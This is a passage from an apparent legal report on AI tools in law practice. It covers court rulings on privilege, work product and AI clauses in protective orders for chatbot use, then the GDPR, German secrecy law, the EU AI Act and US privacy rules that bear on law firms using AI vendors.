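Neither magistrate judge in these two decisions ruled on privilege, so the decisions do not conflict with *Heppner* on that issue. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) notes that Judge Patti did not address privilege. A client can waive privilege by disclosing a communication to almost any outsider, while work product protection generally survives disclosure unless an adversary obtains the material or becomes substantially more likely to. The same chat can therefore be protected as work product even if it is not privileged.

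The decisions do conflict on whether work product protection requires a lawyer's involvement. Warner and Morgan had no lawyers, so each was both party and advocate, and the question hardly arose. Heppner had lawyers but acted apart from them. Dominguez Braswell distinguished his case on that ground and because it was criminal, while the case before her was civil.

The second distinction is less firm than it looks. *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Privilege* is an advisory report published in June 2026 by a New York City Bar Association task force, with a working group that included judges, prosecutors and practising lawyers. It points out that the federal criminal discovery rule protects documents made by a defendant as well as those made by the defence lawyer. Heppner had relied on that rule, but the judge held that it did not apply because it covers only what the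 defence must hand over in discovery, and the FBI had seized his documents under a search warrant. He would have had a better argument if prosecutors had requested the same chats in discovery.

Whether a judge sees a chatbot as a person or as software matters much more for privilege and waiver than for work product. The task force gives this distinction the most weight, saying that Judge Rakoff treated Claude in *Heppner* as a substitute human who receives a disclosure, while the Michigan and Colorado judges treated a chatbot as software. It calls the distinction dispositive, which is too strong for work product. Rakoff denied that protection because no lawyer had asked for the reports, and he would presumably have done the same if Heppner had typed them in Word.

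### What later judges have done

A later Massachusetts ruling, *Shealy v. Seaside Investments*, follows *Heppner*. The plaintiff, in a dispute over a $2 million loan, emailed the loan papers to his girlfriend, who ran them through ChatGPT and sent back a draft letter and other documents. His lawyer was not involved. Berkman (2026), in *Massachusetts court rejects work product protection for AI documents by girlfriend*, reports that Judge Debra Squires-Lee denied work product protection to both the girlfriend's queries and the output because no lawyer had directed the work. The judge reconciled the earlier cases by looking at whether the litigant had a lawyer to consult, as this plaintiff did and Morgan did not.

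On 3 June 2026, Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court privately read the withheld ChatGPT conversations in *Tate v. Legacy*. According to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026), he then ruled that a non-lawyer's conversations can qualify as work product under Texas rules. The plaintiff was a company, and companies generally cannot appear in court without a lawyer, so the absence of a lawyer can't explain the ruling.

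The next day Justice Rhonda Fischer, a New York state trial judge, blocked a subpoena for a litigant's entire ChatGPT account in *Assini v. Hayward*. According to Jones Walker, she held that using an AI tool does not surrender confidentiality or waive work-product protection. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* adds that she relied on the Colorado ruling and distinguished *Heppner* because it was a criminal case.

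A federal court in Florida was more cautious in *Fontainebleau v. Boteach* on 21 October 2026. The defendant wanted to withhold all communications with AI platforms as a block. According to Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026), the court refused, but held that work-product protection can apply even when no lawyer directed the work. The defendant had to provide evidence that each document was prepared for the litigation. This seems the soundest of the rulings, because a person may use one chatbot account for a lawsuit, a holiday and a business plan, and only the conversations about the lawsuit could be work product.

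Of the six civil rulings, only *Shealy* requires a lawyer's direction. The ruling is also hard to reconcile with the wording of the usual civil rule, which Massachusetts largely shares, because the girlfriend was preparing documents "for" a party. But every American decision so far comes from a trial court, and Crowell & Moring list no appellate ruling.

An expert who testifies in a federal civil case must disclose the basis for her opinions. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that a district judge applied this requirement to the AI prompts an expert's team had used to choose documents for her. The team had not kept a complete record of the prompts. A firm that lets an expert's staff search the case file with a legal QA system should expect the other side to ask for the searches.

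### Would the same reasoning reach email?

Critics of *Heppner* argue that if a provider's right to process and disclose content destroys confidentiality, material in email and cloud storage would lose it too, though lawyers have used both for years. Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs a company that makes AI for courts, make this argument in *The Machine Isn't the Interlocutor* (2026). They would first ask whether the information was already privileged or work product, and then whether putting it through software gave up that protection. Rakoff instead asked whether the exchange with Claude was itself a privileged conversation, and on that framing the answer was bound to be no.

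The New York City Bar Association's task force largely agrees. It compared privacy policies across industries and found similar language in many of them. Microsoft, for example, may disclose the content of Outlook emails or private OneDrive files if it believes in good faith that the law requires it. The task force also distinguishes a privacy policy, which is a notice the law requires a company to publish, from a contract that a user agrees to. A company does not obtain a user's consent to spread data by truthfully describing when it could be forced to hand that data over.

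But the comparison with email does not undermine the first ground of *Heppner*. An email to a lawyer is privileged because the recipient is a lawyer, and Heppner's chats were not with a lawyer. The policies also differ more than the task force suggests. The disclosure clauses it quotes from Google, Dropbox and Box depend on a law, legal process or a government request. Anthropic's, as the judge read it, allowed disclosure in a dispute without a subpoena, and the company also trained on what users typed. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling against McCormack and Klapper on the ground that the machine does take part in a conversation. The task force concedes that an AI tool engages with the substance of a message in a way that an email service does not.

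The objection seriously weakens the footnote on waiver. A client who forwards his lawyer's advice from one of his own Gmail accounts to another has not told anyone, and few judges would say he had waived privilege. If Anthropic's staff never look at the advice, it is not obvious why pasting it into Claude for an explanation should be so different.

The task force supports this view with technical facts and constitutional law. On the technical side, it argues that a model does not change when it answers a question, and that even if the company later trains on a prompt, the model is very unlikely to reproduce a unique text for another user. An opponent could, however, obtain the stored chat log. This is a useful correction, but a footnote in the task force's own report weakens it as a legal argument, because waiver usually depends on whether a disclosure was made, not on whether the outsider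 can remember it.

The constitutional argument draws on cases about government searches. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in email stored with a provider, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held the same for phone location records. The task force regards these cases as setting the minimum protection against waiver. They show that people can use an intermediary and still keep their privacy, but they require the government to get a warrant, and the FBI had one in *Heppner*. Privilege is a stronger protection because it keeps a document from the government even when the search was lawful.

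The task force is more convincing when it considers the purpose of the waiver rule. A person who hears a secret may repeat it or have to testify about it. A judge could ask whether using the tool created a comparable risk, which would depend on who at the provider can read the text and what the contract lets the company do with it. Under that test, waiver would be likely for a consumer account that allows training and discretionary disclosure, and unlikely for a business account that forbids both. Saiber's *Federal Court Rules Client's AI-Generated Documents Not Privileged* (2026) also predicts that the reasoning based on the privacy policy will be challenged on appeal.

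### Tools that lawyers supply

No court has yet decided whether a business contract that forbids training and disclosure would have changed the result in *Heppner*, according to the New York City Bar Association. Such a contract would address the finding on confidentiality, but Claude would still not be a lawyer. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) therefore warns that the ruling extends to some business systems that let non-lawyers ask legal questions. For example, an employee who asks a company's secure contract chatbot whether a supplier can sue has not consulted a lawyer. The article suggests setting up such chatbots as agents of the company's lawyers and having the lawyers oversee their use.

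A lawyer who uses a vetted system is in a much stronger position. Her prompts in a lawsuit are a lawyer's own work, which meets even the strict test in *Heppner*. Her prompts on a deal like the merger are usually not work product, so their protection depends on privilege, which the rulings that favour AI users barely address. The associate's prompts about the buyer's position should be privileged if they pass on the client's request for advice and the vendor acts as the firm's agent under a duty of secrecy. That follows from older cases on interpreters and accountants, but no court has yet applied those cases to a legal QA system.

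A firm that offers its clients a tool can rely on the possibility that Rakoff left open, and should tell them in writing to use the tool for a stated purpose so that the lawyer can give advice. A tenant who types her account of an eviction into a legal-aid body's intake system at its request is better placed than one who types it into ChatGPT and brings the printout along. The city bar's task force also advises lawyers to warn clients in writing about using consumer chatbots on their own, and to tell them not to use the "share" buttons on a chat about their case, because these can create a public web page. Kurt Fliegauf, a litigator whom Berkman interviewed, gives clients a more immediate reason to be careful, which is that a prompt can contain a damning admission.

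### England and elsewhere

The first English ruling to mention the subject uses stricter language than any of the American ones. A solicitor had admitted putting client documents into ChatGPT, and the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, was considering his conduct under its power to discipline the lawyers who appear before it. In *Munir*, published on 19 February 2026, it stated that uploading confidential documents to an "open-source" tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain, breaches client confidentiality and waives privilege. Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT* reports that Judge Fiona Lindsley expected lawyers who had done this to report themselves to their regulator. She considered closed tools "such as Microsoft Copilot" free of these risks.

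The remark about privilege does not bind later courts because, as Osborne Clarke explain, the case was about professional conduct. The Law Gazette still treats the reasoning as general and says every solicitor who uses AI should understand it. Regulators can also act on non-binding remarks, so solicitors would be unwise to ignore this one.

The tribunal's description of the technology is wrong. Spencer West's *Pasting away privilege* notes that ChatGPT is a proprietary service hosted by its owner, not open-source software that anyone can download and run. In *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, a guide for barristers, Fields disputes that an upload amounts to publication. Other users cannot ordinarily search or read what somebody has typed. English courts have also long accepted that a client can show a privileged document to one outsider in confidence without losing privilege against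 everybody else. A better argument for the tribunal's conclusion would start, as the New York opinion did, with what the provider's terms allow it to do. By that measure, Copilot as a whole cannot be assumed safe either, because Microsoft sells consumer and business versions under different terms.

Courts in other countries have said less on this question. In *התייעצתם עם AI לפני שפניתם לעו"ד. תצטרכו לחשוף את השיחה?*, an article on the New York and Texas decisions, Gil (2026) wrote in June that the same dispute might soon reach Israeli courts.

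### AI clauses in protective orders

Privilege and work product concern a party's own material. In discovery, a party also receives the other side's confidential material, and judges have been much less willing to trust public chatbots with it. Protective orders began to mention AI in early 2026. Law360's *4 Emerging Approaches to AI Protective Order Language* identifies four types of clause and describes the one in *Morgan* as the most detailed.

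Both sides in that case proposed wording, and Dominguez Braswell adopted neither. Morgan would have allowed any "secure, closed-circuit" platform whose terms forbade training and human review. Dominguez Braswell thought this dealt mainly with hackers and too little with what the provider might do. She thought the company's version seemed to fit the exact contracts it already had with its AI suppliers.

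Her clause bars anyone from putting confidential information into an AI platform unless a contract prohibits the provider from storing or using inputs to train or improve its model. The contract must also prohibit the provider from disclosing inputs to others unless disclosure is essential to running the service, and any company that receives them must be under equally strict duties. The provider must delete the information on request. A party who wants to use such a tool must keep written proof of these terms.

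For a legal QA system, that means collecting proof for every company in the chain. The wording on storage could forbid all storage or only storage for training. The second reading fits better with the right to deletion, which would be pointless if nothing could be stored. The clause also fits badly with a model that a party downloads and runs on its own computer. No data leaves the machine, but there may be no provider contract with the required promises, so a literal reading could exclude the option that exposes the least information.

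Five days earlier, Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas had gone further in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc*. Residents living within three miles of a chemical plant in Kansas City were suing its present and former owners over toxic emissions. The protective order already confined confidential documents to closed AI tools. Mitchell extended the restriction to everything produced in discovery, including documents nobody had marked confidential.

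The owners mainly argued that an open tool learns from what people enter, so nobody can take back a document that later turns out to be privileged. They added that the government classes their industry as critical infrastructure, and that wholesale uploads might breach the GDPR. The residents replied that these fears were speculative and that the order would raise their costs and restrict their free speech. They also pointed out that they could still post the same documents on a website.

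Judge Mitchell accepted that last point as a fact and used it to answer the free-speech objection, since the order does not stop anyone from publishing. Oddly, this means the residents may give a document to a newspaper but may not ask ChatGPT to summarise it. She reasoned that public AI tools gather information on a new scale and do not let anyone retrieve it. She also thought companies would hand over more, with fewer deletions, if they knew their files would stay out of open tools.

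That incentive is a good practical reason, because large productions always contain material that turns out to be irrelevant or wrongly marked. The GDPR reasoning is weaker. The judge relied on the lack of consent from the people named in the files, but consent is only one of several grounds on which the GDPR allows processing. She also assumed that an open tool always trains on its inputs, though both Anthropic and OpenAI let consumers opt out. The parties in a Nevada case, *Stansfield v. IBM*, agreed to a clause that takes account of this. JetStream Security's *Nevada Federal Court Bars Uploading Discovery Into Public AI Tools* reports that the April 2026 order allows a public tool for confidential documents if the user can configure it not to train on them.

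A party's AI conversations can be protected as work product even if the party may have breached a protective order by putting confidential material into the tool. In the Texas case, the executive kept his ChatGPT conversations private, but Minerva26's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he had to identify every discovery document he had put into the tool. The judge did not decide whether he had breached the order.

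### Giving an agent access to a folder

Most AI clauses refer to uploading or submitting a document, which suggests a person choosing a file and sending it. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, another Kansas case, the files never left their folder. Alan Tillman was defending himself against a trademark claim. In *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, Robinson (2026) traces the dispute to a model clause that the Kansas federal court added to its standard protective order in December 2025. The clause required anyone submitting confidential information to an AI tool to ensure that the tool was secure, that unauthorised people could not access the information, and that the information would be deleted at the end of the case. Airbnb and Tillman tightened the clause by requiring a party who "intends to submit" material to certify each safeguard in writing first.

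Tillman kept Airbnb's confidential files in a folder on his own hard drive. He let Codex, an OpenAI agent that can work with files on the user's computer, open that folder while working on the case. He did not give Airbnb a certificate. At his deposition in July 2026, he said that "nothing has been uploaded" but conceded that AI had examined a confidential expert report.

On 2 December 2026 Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that Tillman had violated the order. At an earlier conference she had said that she could not see, "under any read of the English language", how giving Codex access to all the files was not submitting them. Tillman had asked her to define submission as an AI program's intentional selection, retrieval, indexing or review of a document. She found the change unnecessary and noted that he would have violated the order even under his own definition, since Codex had reviewed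 Airbnb's documents.

The result also makes technical sense, because the model behind an agent like Codex normally runs on the provider's servers, so any local file it reads has to be sent there. It is less certain whether access alone would be enough if the agent had never opened anything, because Tillman admitted that it had. The judge's remark at the conference suggests that it would. It is safer for a firm to assume so, because many legal QA systems connect to the firm's entire document store. If that store contains an opponent's production, the firm may have submitted all of it when it turned on the connection, before any lawyer asked a question. A firm can avoid this by not giving the system access to the folders that hold such material.

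The judge permanently barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to move the files where his AI tools could not access them and to pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for briefing the sanctions motion. She refused to ban him from using AI in the rest of the case or to strike the documents he had drafted with it. He can still object to the order before the district judge. Robinson also reports that Tillman said he could not certify what his provider's backup systems retained, so he might have been unable to comply even if he had tried.

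### Who can afford a compliant tool?

Morgan complained that a restriction on AI would leave him without modern tools while his opponent's law firm kept its own. Dominguez Braswell agreed that her clause would bar most free and cheap tools for confidential documents, and that this disadvantages people without lawyers. Business accounts that satisfy the clause, she wrote, may be sold only to organisations or cost more than such a person can afford. She imposed it anyway because she thought the risk to the company's information was real. In *Jeffries*, Judge Mitchell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas was less sympathetic. The residents had put no figure on the extra cost, and the court found the burden equal because the same rule bound both sides. A shared rule is harder on one side when the other already owns a closed system, but the residents had lawyers and could have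 supplied an estimate.

When documents are properly confidential, the owner of the secrets has the better claim. The owner did not choose to hand them over and has no contract with the recipient's AI provider. In an employment case, the files may also hold medical or pay records of other workers who are not part of the case. A self-represented party can still use any tool for research, drafting and his own documents. The restriction may also be less of a burden than the Colorado judge feared. The city bar's task force notes that Anthropic and OpenAI do not train on data from their business products by default, and Tillman had a Business account. He lost because he hadn't certified the safeguards, which suggests that the harder part for someone without a lawyer is obtaining and understanding the provider's terms.

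The balance changes when the restriction covers documents that nobody needs to keep secret. An opponent can then make a case more expensive by producing many documents, which the other side must read by hand or buy a closed tool to review. The same can happen under a narrower order if a company stamps everything confidential, and Dominguez Braswell strongly warned the parties in *Morgan* against doing so. A clause like the one in *Stansfield* seems enough for ordinary business records, with stricter conditions for trade secrets and personal files. If those conditions would prevent one side from using AI tools, a judge could make the wealthier party pay for a compliant account for the length of the case. Neither the Colorado order nor *Jeffries* considers this option.

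## What do privacy and security laws require?

Many people named in a law firm's files are not its clients and have no lawsuit in which to ask for a protective order. In the merger example, the competitor's old purchase agreement names the founder who sold her shares and lists her company's employees. If the associate works in the firm's Frankfurt office, the GDPR governs how the firm handles these people's data, even when the vendor's servers are outside Europe. German secrecy law also applies and makes some disclosures a crime.

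### Who is responsible for the data

The GDPR divides duties between a controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explains how to distinguish the two in its advisory *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021). Roles depend on what each party actually does, so a contract that calls the vendor a processor helps to show its role but does not always settle it. A processor may choose practical details such as the technical safeguards, and a party can be a controller without having access to the data.

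In the 2020 draft of the guidelines, quoted in a consultation reply titled *Questions about de guidelines on the concepts of controller and processor*, a law firm that a company hires for a dispute is a controller because it decides what information to use and how, and the client gives it no instructions about personal data. The same is true of most deals. The National Law Review reported that, under the draft, an accounting firm would instead be a processor if no law defined its tasks and the client gave it very detailed instructions. A law firm that only hosts a document review to a client's specification could also be a processor for the same reason.

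A vendor such as Harvey is normally the firm's processor, and the cloud and model companies it uses are sub-processors. The buyer and the competitor are controllers of their own records.

As a controller, the firm needs a legal ground for each use of the data. The founder is not a client and never agreed to appear in a search index, so the firm would probably rely on its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against hers. The firm obtained her details to complete one purchase and would now be searching them to advise a different client. Unless she consents or a specific law permits it, the GDPR allows this new purpose only if it is compatible with the original one.

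The GDPR limits controllers to the personal data that their purpose requires. Comparing indemnity caps does not require anyone's name, so the firm can leave signature pages and employee schedules out of the collection it searches for precedents. It usually does not have to notify the founder, because the GDPR's notice requirement does not cover information that a lawyer must keep secret by law.

### The contract with the vendor

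Article 28 of the GDPR requires a written contract between the controller (here, the law firm) and the processor (the vendor). The contract must describe the processing, including its purpose and duration, the types of data and the groups of people concerned. The vendor must promise to act only on the firm's documented instructions, bind its staff to confidentiality, secure the data, and help the firm answer requests from the people concerned and deal with breaches. When the service ends, the vendor must delete or return the data, as the firm chooses. The vendor may bring in another company only with the firm's written authorisation, must impose the same duties on that company, and remains liable to the firm if those duties are not met.

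Freshfields notes that a processor may depart from its instructions when EU or member-state law requires it to. An order from an American court does not fall within that exception. A provider that receives such an order may have to break either American or EU law, and its law-firm customer may never learn of the order, because these orders sometimes forbid the provider to disclose them.

The contract must also allow the firm to audit the vendor, but this right is weak in practice. The *Technical guide on the use of AI tools and models by lawyers* (2026), advisory guidance from the European bars' council (CCBE), says that vendors usually just show certificates and that the largest providers often refuse to negotiate terms for individual customers. It advises lawyers to consider both a contract's terms and their chances of enforcing them.

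A firm must also keep track of the other companies its vendor uses to process client data. In an October 2024 opinion, the EDPB said that a controller should decide case by case whether to ask for copies of the contracts between its processor and the companies further down the chain. For the associate's question, the firm should at least know which companies compute the embeddings, run the model and store the logs.

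### When a vendor uses the data for itself

Under Article 28, a processor that decides its own purposes for the data counts as a controller for that use. If the vendor trains its general product on the founder's agreement, it is no longer working for the firm and needs its own legal ground for the training. The firm also needs a legal ground for giving the vendor the founder's data for that use. If the firm and the vendor decided on the training together, for instance in return for a discount, they could become joint controllers.

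Vendors' published terms do not always make this easy to judge. *Assessing Risk & Protecting Personal Data* (Cook, 2026) examines the policies for two AI research assistants, CoCounsel from Westlaw's owner Thomson Reuters and Protégé from LexisNexis. LexisNexis now states that it does not train Protégé on prompts. Thomson Reuters' privacy statement covers AI prompts and permits the company to use personal information to improve its services and develop new ones. Cook's inference that the company probably trains CoCounsel on what lawyers enter goes too far, because a general privacy statement does not show what a firm's own contract allows. But the wording would let the company use personal information for its own purposes, so a firm subject to the GDPR should get a contract that rules out such use.

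Cook also notes that the parent companies of both products sell personal records to law-enforcement agencies, including US immigration authorities. She says lawyers' research data could reach those agencies, though she gives no example of this happening. Even the possibility matters to an immigration lawyer, and a contract that keeps prompts within the product protects against it better than a promise not to train on them.

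Abuse monitoring is harder to classify because when a model provider's staff read flagged prompts, they do so partly to keep the service safe for customers and partly to protect the provider. The firm should ask the vendor which role the provider claims for this work and whether the monitoring can be switched off.

### Security, impact assessments and sensitive data

Article 32 of the GDPR requires both controller and processor to take security measures that suit the risk, given the state of the art and the cost. It mentions encryption, replacing names with codes, the ability to restore data after a failure, and regular testing. The requirement resembles the American standard of reasonable efforts, but it protects the people whose data is in the file, whoever the client is, and it binds the vendor directly.

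The ethical wall counts as a data-protection measure under this article. If the buyer's team opens the competitor's employee schedule without authority, that is a personal data breach even though no data has left the firm. The firm must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put the people concerned at risk. If the risk is high, the firm must also tell those people. A vendor that discovers a breach must tell the firm without undue delay.

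Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk, especially when it uses new technology. The firm describes the processing and its purpose, judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, identifies the risks to people and sets out its safeguards. If a high risk remains, the firm must consult the regulator before starting. Large-scale use of sensitive data always requires an assessment. Under the GDPR's preamble, an individual lawyer's client files do not count as large-scale, so a sole practitioner may be exempt. A firm that indexes all its matters should assume it needs an assessment.

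The assessment for the purchase agreement would have to consider what the employee schedule contains. Article 9 generally prohibits using data about health, trade-union membership, religion, ethnic origin and a few other matters. One exception covers data necessary for legal claims, so a medical report can be used in an injury case. A company purchase is not a legal claim, so the firm has no obvious ground for indexing a note that an employee is on long-term sick leave.

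Under Article 10, a private firm may process data about criminal convictions and offences only if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. The legal-claims exception in Article 9 does not apply to this data. National laws differ. Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, for example, permits such processing for legal advice and legal claims. A firm with several European offices may therefore be able to put a criminal case file into the system in one country but not in another.

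### Sending data abroad

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). If a support engineer in California opens an agreement stored in a European data centre, any personal data in it has been transferred.

A firm has two main ways to send personal data outside the European Economic Area. It can send the data to a country whose protection the European Commission has declared adequate. For the United States, the Commission's July 2023 decision covers only companies that have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's General Court upheld the decision in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. Otherwise, the firm can use the Commission's standard contractual clauses, but it must also assess whether the destination's law would undermine them. An exception covers transfers necessary for legal claims, but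 it is meant for occasional use and would not support a tool that lawyers query every day.

Most data transfers in this chain happen between the vendor and its subcontractors. The EDPB says that the controller, here the law firm, stays responsible even for these transfers. The company sending the data should prepare the documentation, and the firm should assess it and be able to show it to the regulator.

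### Germany's secrecy statutes

Because the clause identifies no living person, none of these rules protects the indemnity cap, but section 203 of the German Criminal Code does. In the English translation published by juris, it punishes a lawyer who unlawfully discloses another's secret, and it expressly includes business secrets. The penalty is a fine or up to one year in prison, rising to two years if the lawyer acts for payment, for gain or to cause harm. Prosecutors act only on request. German law generally requires intent for a crime, so an associate who passes on the 12 per cent figure without suspecting where it came from would probably not commit one.

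Section 203 allows a lawyer to reveal secrets to people who assist in the work, as far as this is necessary to use their services. They may in turn reveal the secrets to their own subcontractors on the same condition. The criminal law also applies to those who assist, so an engineer at the vendor who leaks the agreement faces the same basic penalty as a lawyer who leaked it. A lawyer who failed to ensure that the vendor was bound to secrecy is also liable, but only if somebody there then discloses a secret. Under the next section of the code, anyone bound by section 203 who exploits a secret without authority faces up to two years in prison. This might apply to a vendor that trained a commercial product on clients' trade secrets.

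Section 43e of the Federal Lawyers' Act sets out what the lawyer must do to use this permission. *KI im Kanzleialltag* (2025), a German journal article, treats it as the basis for using cloud AI services. Rechtsanwaltskammer Hamburg's *Inanspruchnahme von Dienstleistungen*, a notice from the Hamburg bar, lists the conditions. The lawyer must choose the supplier carefully and give it access only to what the service requires. They must also have a contract in text form, such as an email. The contract must bind the supplier to secrecy, warn it of the criminal penalties and forbid it to learn more than it needs. It must also state whether the supplier may use subcontractors and, if so, require the supplier to bind them to secrecy too. If the supplier breaks these terms, the lawyer must end the arrangement at once.

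The Düsseldorf bar's model undertaking, *Mustertext zu § 43e BRAO* (Rechtsanwaltskammer Düsseldorf, 2018), makes the supplier's duty last indefinitely, even after the contract and the client's matter have ended. The bar's leaflet, *Merkblatt zu § 43e BRAO* (Rechtsanwaltskammer Düsseldorf, 2018), stresses that the conditions are narrow. The one that most affects an AI tool is the need for access. A firm does not have to prove that it needs AI, but the vendor may see only what it needs to answer the firm's questions. Section 43e would not cover training a product for other customers, because that is not part of answering the firm's questions.

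The client must also consent if the service directly serves a single matter. According to Rechtsanwaltskammer Hamburg, this depends on whether the matter creates a particular need for the service, not on the form of the contract or whether the fee is flat. An annual licence therefore does not by itself exempt a firm from asking for consent. Even if the client consents, the lawyer needs the secrecy contract unless the client expressly waives it.

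For services performed abroad, section 43e requires protection of secrets comparable to Germany's. The Munich bar's *Outsourcing von Anwaltskanzleien* says this matters particularly for IT services. According to the Hamburg notice, lawyers can usually assume that other EU countries meet the standard, but must check every other country case by case. An American vendor could therefore satisfy the GDPR through the Data Privacy Framework and still fail this test, because the framework covers personal data, not lawyers' secrets. The statute makes an exception for secrets that do not need such protection. That may cover encrypted files the supplier cannot read, but a model has to process readable text.

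CCBE notes that national professional rules may require a provider to tell the lawyer immediately if the authorities search or seize data. Smaller providers may agree to this, but large ones often refuse or limit it. Some countries also give a lawyer's own office extra protection against searches, which may not extend to a rented data centre.

### The EU AI Act: lawyers and courts

The AI Act, a binding regulation in force since 1 August 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by their intended use. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and systems used similarly in arbitration and other alternative dispute resolution. Lawyers advising clients are not judicial authorities, so a legal QA system intended for a law firm is not high-risk on this ground. The same software could be high-risk if its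 provider offered it to judges for deciding cases. A court tool that only performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents, can fall outside the category.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation, and build in security and human oversight. A court that uses such a system has lighter duties, such as supervising and monitoring it and keeping its logs.

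These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. It was published on 24 July and has been in force since 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. High-risk AI built into regulated products, which would rarely include a legal QA system, has until 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*.

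Some transparency duties already apply to providers of ordinary tools. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, notes that the delay does not cover systems that interact directly with people. A chatbot that interviews a tenant for a legal-aid body must therefore make clear to the tenant that it is AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of text generators placed on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to make their output detectable as AI-generated.

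A tool outside the Act's high-risk category may still be unsafe for confidential client information. The Act does not authorise anyone to process that information, so the GDPR and the secrecy statutes apply in full even to tools that the Act barely regulates.

### Should the American rules copy Europe's?

Cook argues that the ABA should add a version of the EU's risk tiers to Model Rule 1.6 on confidentiality. In her view, the ABA has reacted slowly, and Formal Opinion 512 mostly restates old rules. She proposes that lawyers assign each use of AI to a tier before starting. Scheduling or correcting grammar would be minimal-risk if the lawyer entered no sensitive information. Drafting a malpractice memo without the client's medical or identifying details would be limited-risk, and the lawyer would have to tell the client. Entering those details could make the task high-risk, even with the client's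 consent. The lawyer would then have to minimise the data, rule out training on it or sharing it, check the vendor's security and record what information the tool received.

The proposal departs from the AI Act in an important way. The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, and a lawyer's tool does not become high-risk because somebody pastes a medical record into it. Cook's tiers depend on the data entered, which makes them closer to a GDPR impact assessment. That is probably the better model for lawyers, since the same tool can be harmless for one question and dangerous for the next. (She also dates the Act to 2023, but the EU adopted it on 13 June 2024.)

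Cook addresses the objection that the Model Rules are deliberately general so that they can keep up with technology. She answers that the ABA amended them in 2012 for less dramatic changes. That shows the ABA can amend the rules, but not that it needs to, because Opinion 512 already requires lawyers to assess the risks and read the vendor's terms. Her scheme would usefully add a written record and an explicit limit on reuse. But it starts from personal data, so a lawyer following it could place the competitor's cap clause in the lowest tier unless "sensitive information" clearly included commercial terms. The existing American duty covers the clause without any classification.

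### United States: health data and state laws

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. Under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, a law firm that receives patient information from a hospital or health insurer to give that client legal advice is a "business associate". The firm must sign an agreement that limits how it uses the records, and HIPAA's security rule applies to it directly. A firm that represents an injured patient and obtains the same records with the patient's authorisation is not a business associate, though its duty of confidentiality still covers the records.

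If the buyer in the merger were a hospital group that gave the firm patient files, the firm could put them into a legal QA system only after the vendor, like the firm, had signed a business associate agreement. Each subcontractor that stores or processes the files needs such an agreement with the company that hired it. Under the US health department's 2016 cloud guidance, a company that stores encrypted patient records is a business associate even if it does not hold the key. The firm should also use no more patient information than the task requires, which is a reason not to index a whole hospital archive to answer questions about leases. If the firm discovers a breach, it must tell the hospital group without unreasonable delay and within 60 days.

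Every state has a breach-notice law, and many also require reasonable security. These laws usually cover much less than the GDPR. Massachusetts regulations, binding since March 2010, protect a resident's name when it appears with a Social Security, driver's licence or financial account number. They would cover a payroll file with Social Security numbers but not a list of employees and salaries. Anyone who holds such data must have a written security programme, encrypt the data when sending it over public networks, and require service providers by contract to protect it.

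Since December 2024, New York has required businesses to notify affected residents within 30 days of discovering a breach. A firm holding a client's data must tell the client immediately. But New York does not count good-faith access by an employee for the firm's own purposes as a breach, as long as the data is not disclosed further. If an AI answer shows an associate the wrong payroll file, the firm might therefore have to report the incident in Frankfurt but not in New York.

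### Rules that clients pass on

Clients in regulated industries also have to supervise their suppliers, including law firms. New York's financial regulator requires the banks and insurers it licenses to set security standards for outside companies that can access their data. In October 2025 it issued advisory guidance suggesting contract terms on whether a supplier may use that data to train AI models. The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule requires many lenders and other finance companies to choose capable service providers, bind them by contract and reassess them periodically.

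Clients pass these duties on through outside-counsel guidelines, a company's standard terms for the law firms it hires. The guidelines bind a firm by contract once it accepts them. They may forbid the use of generative AI without written approval, require data to be stored in a particular country, or set a deadline of a day or two for reporting a breach. They can be much stricter than any statute, and they protect commercial information as well as personal data.

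A firm with hundreds of clients may have accepted hundreds of different sets of terms. If the competitor's guidelines prohibit AI tools, the firm may not upload the competitor's purchase agreement, even into a collection that only the competitor's team can search. Somebody has to turn each restriction into a setting for the matter before the system connects to the document store, because a lawyer typing a question cannot be expected to remember the restrictions.

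### What a security certificate proves

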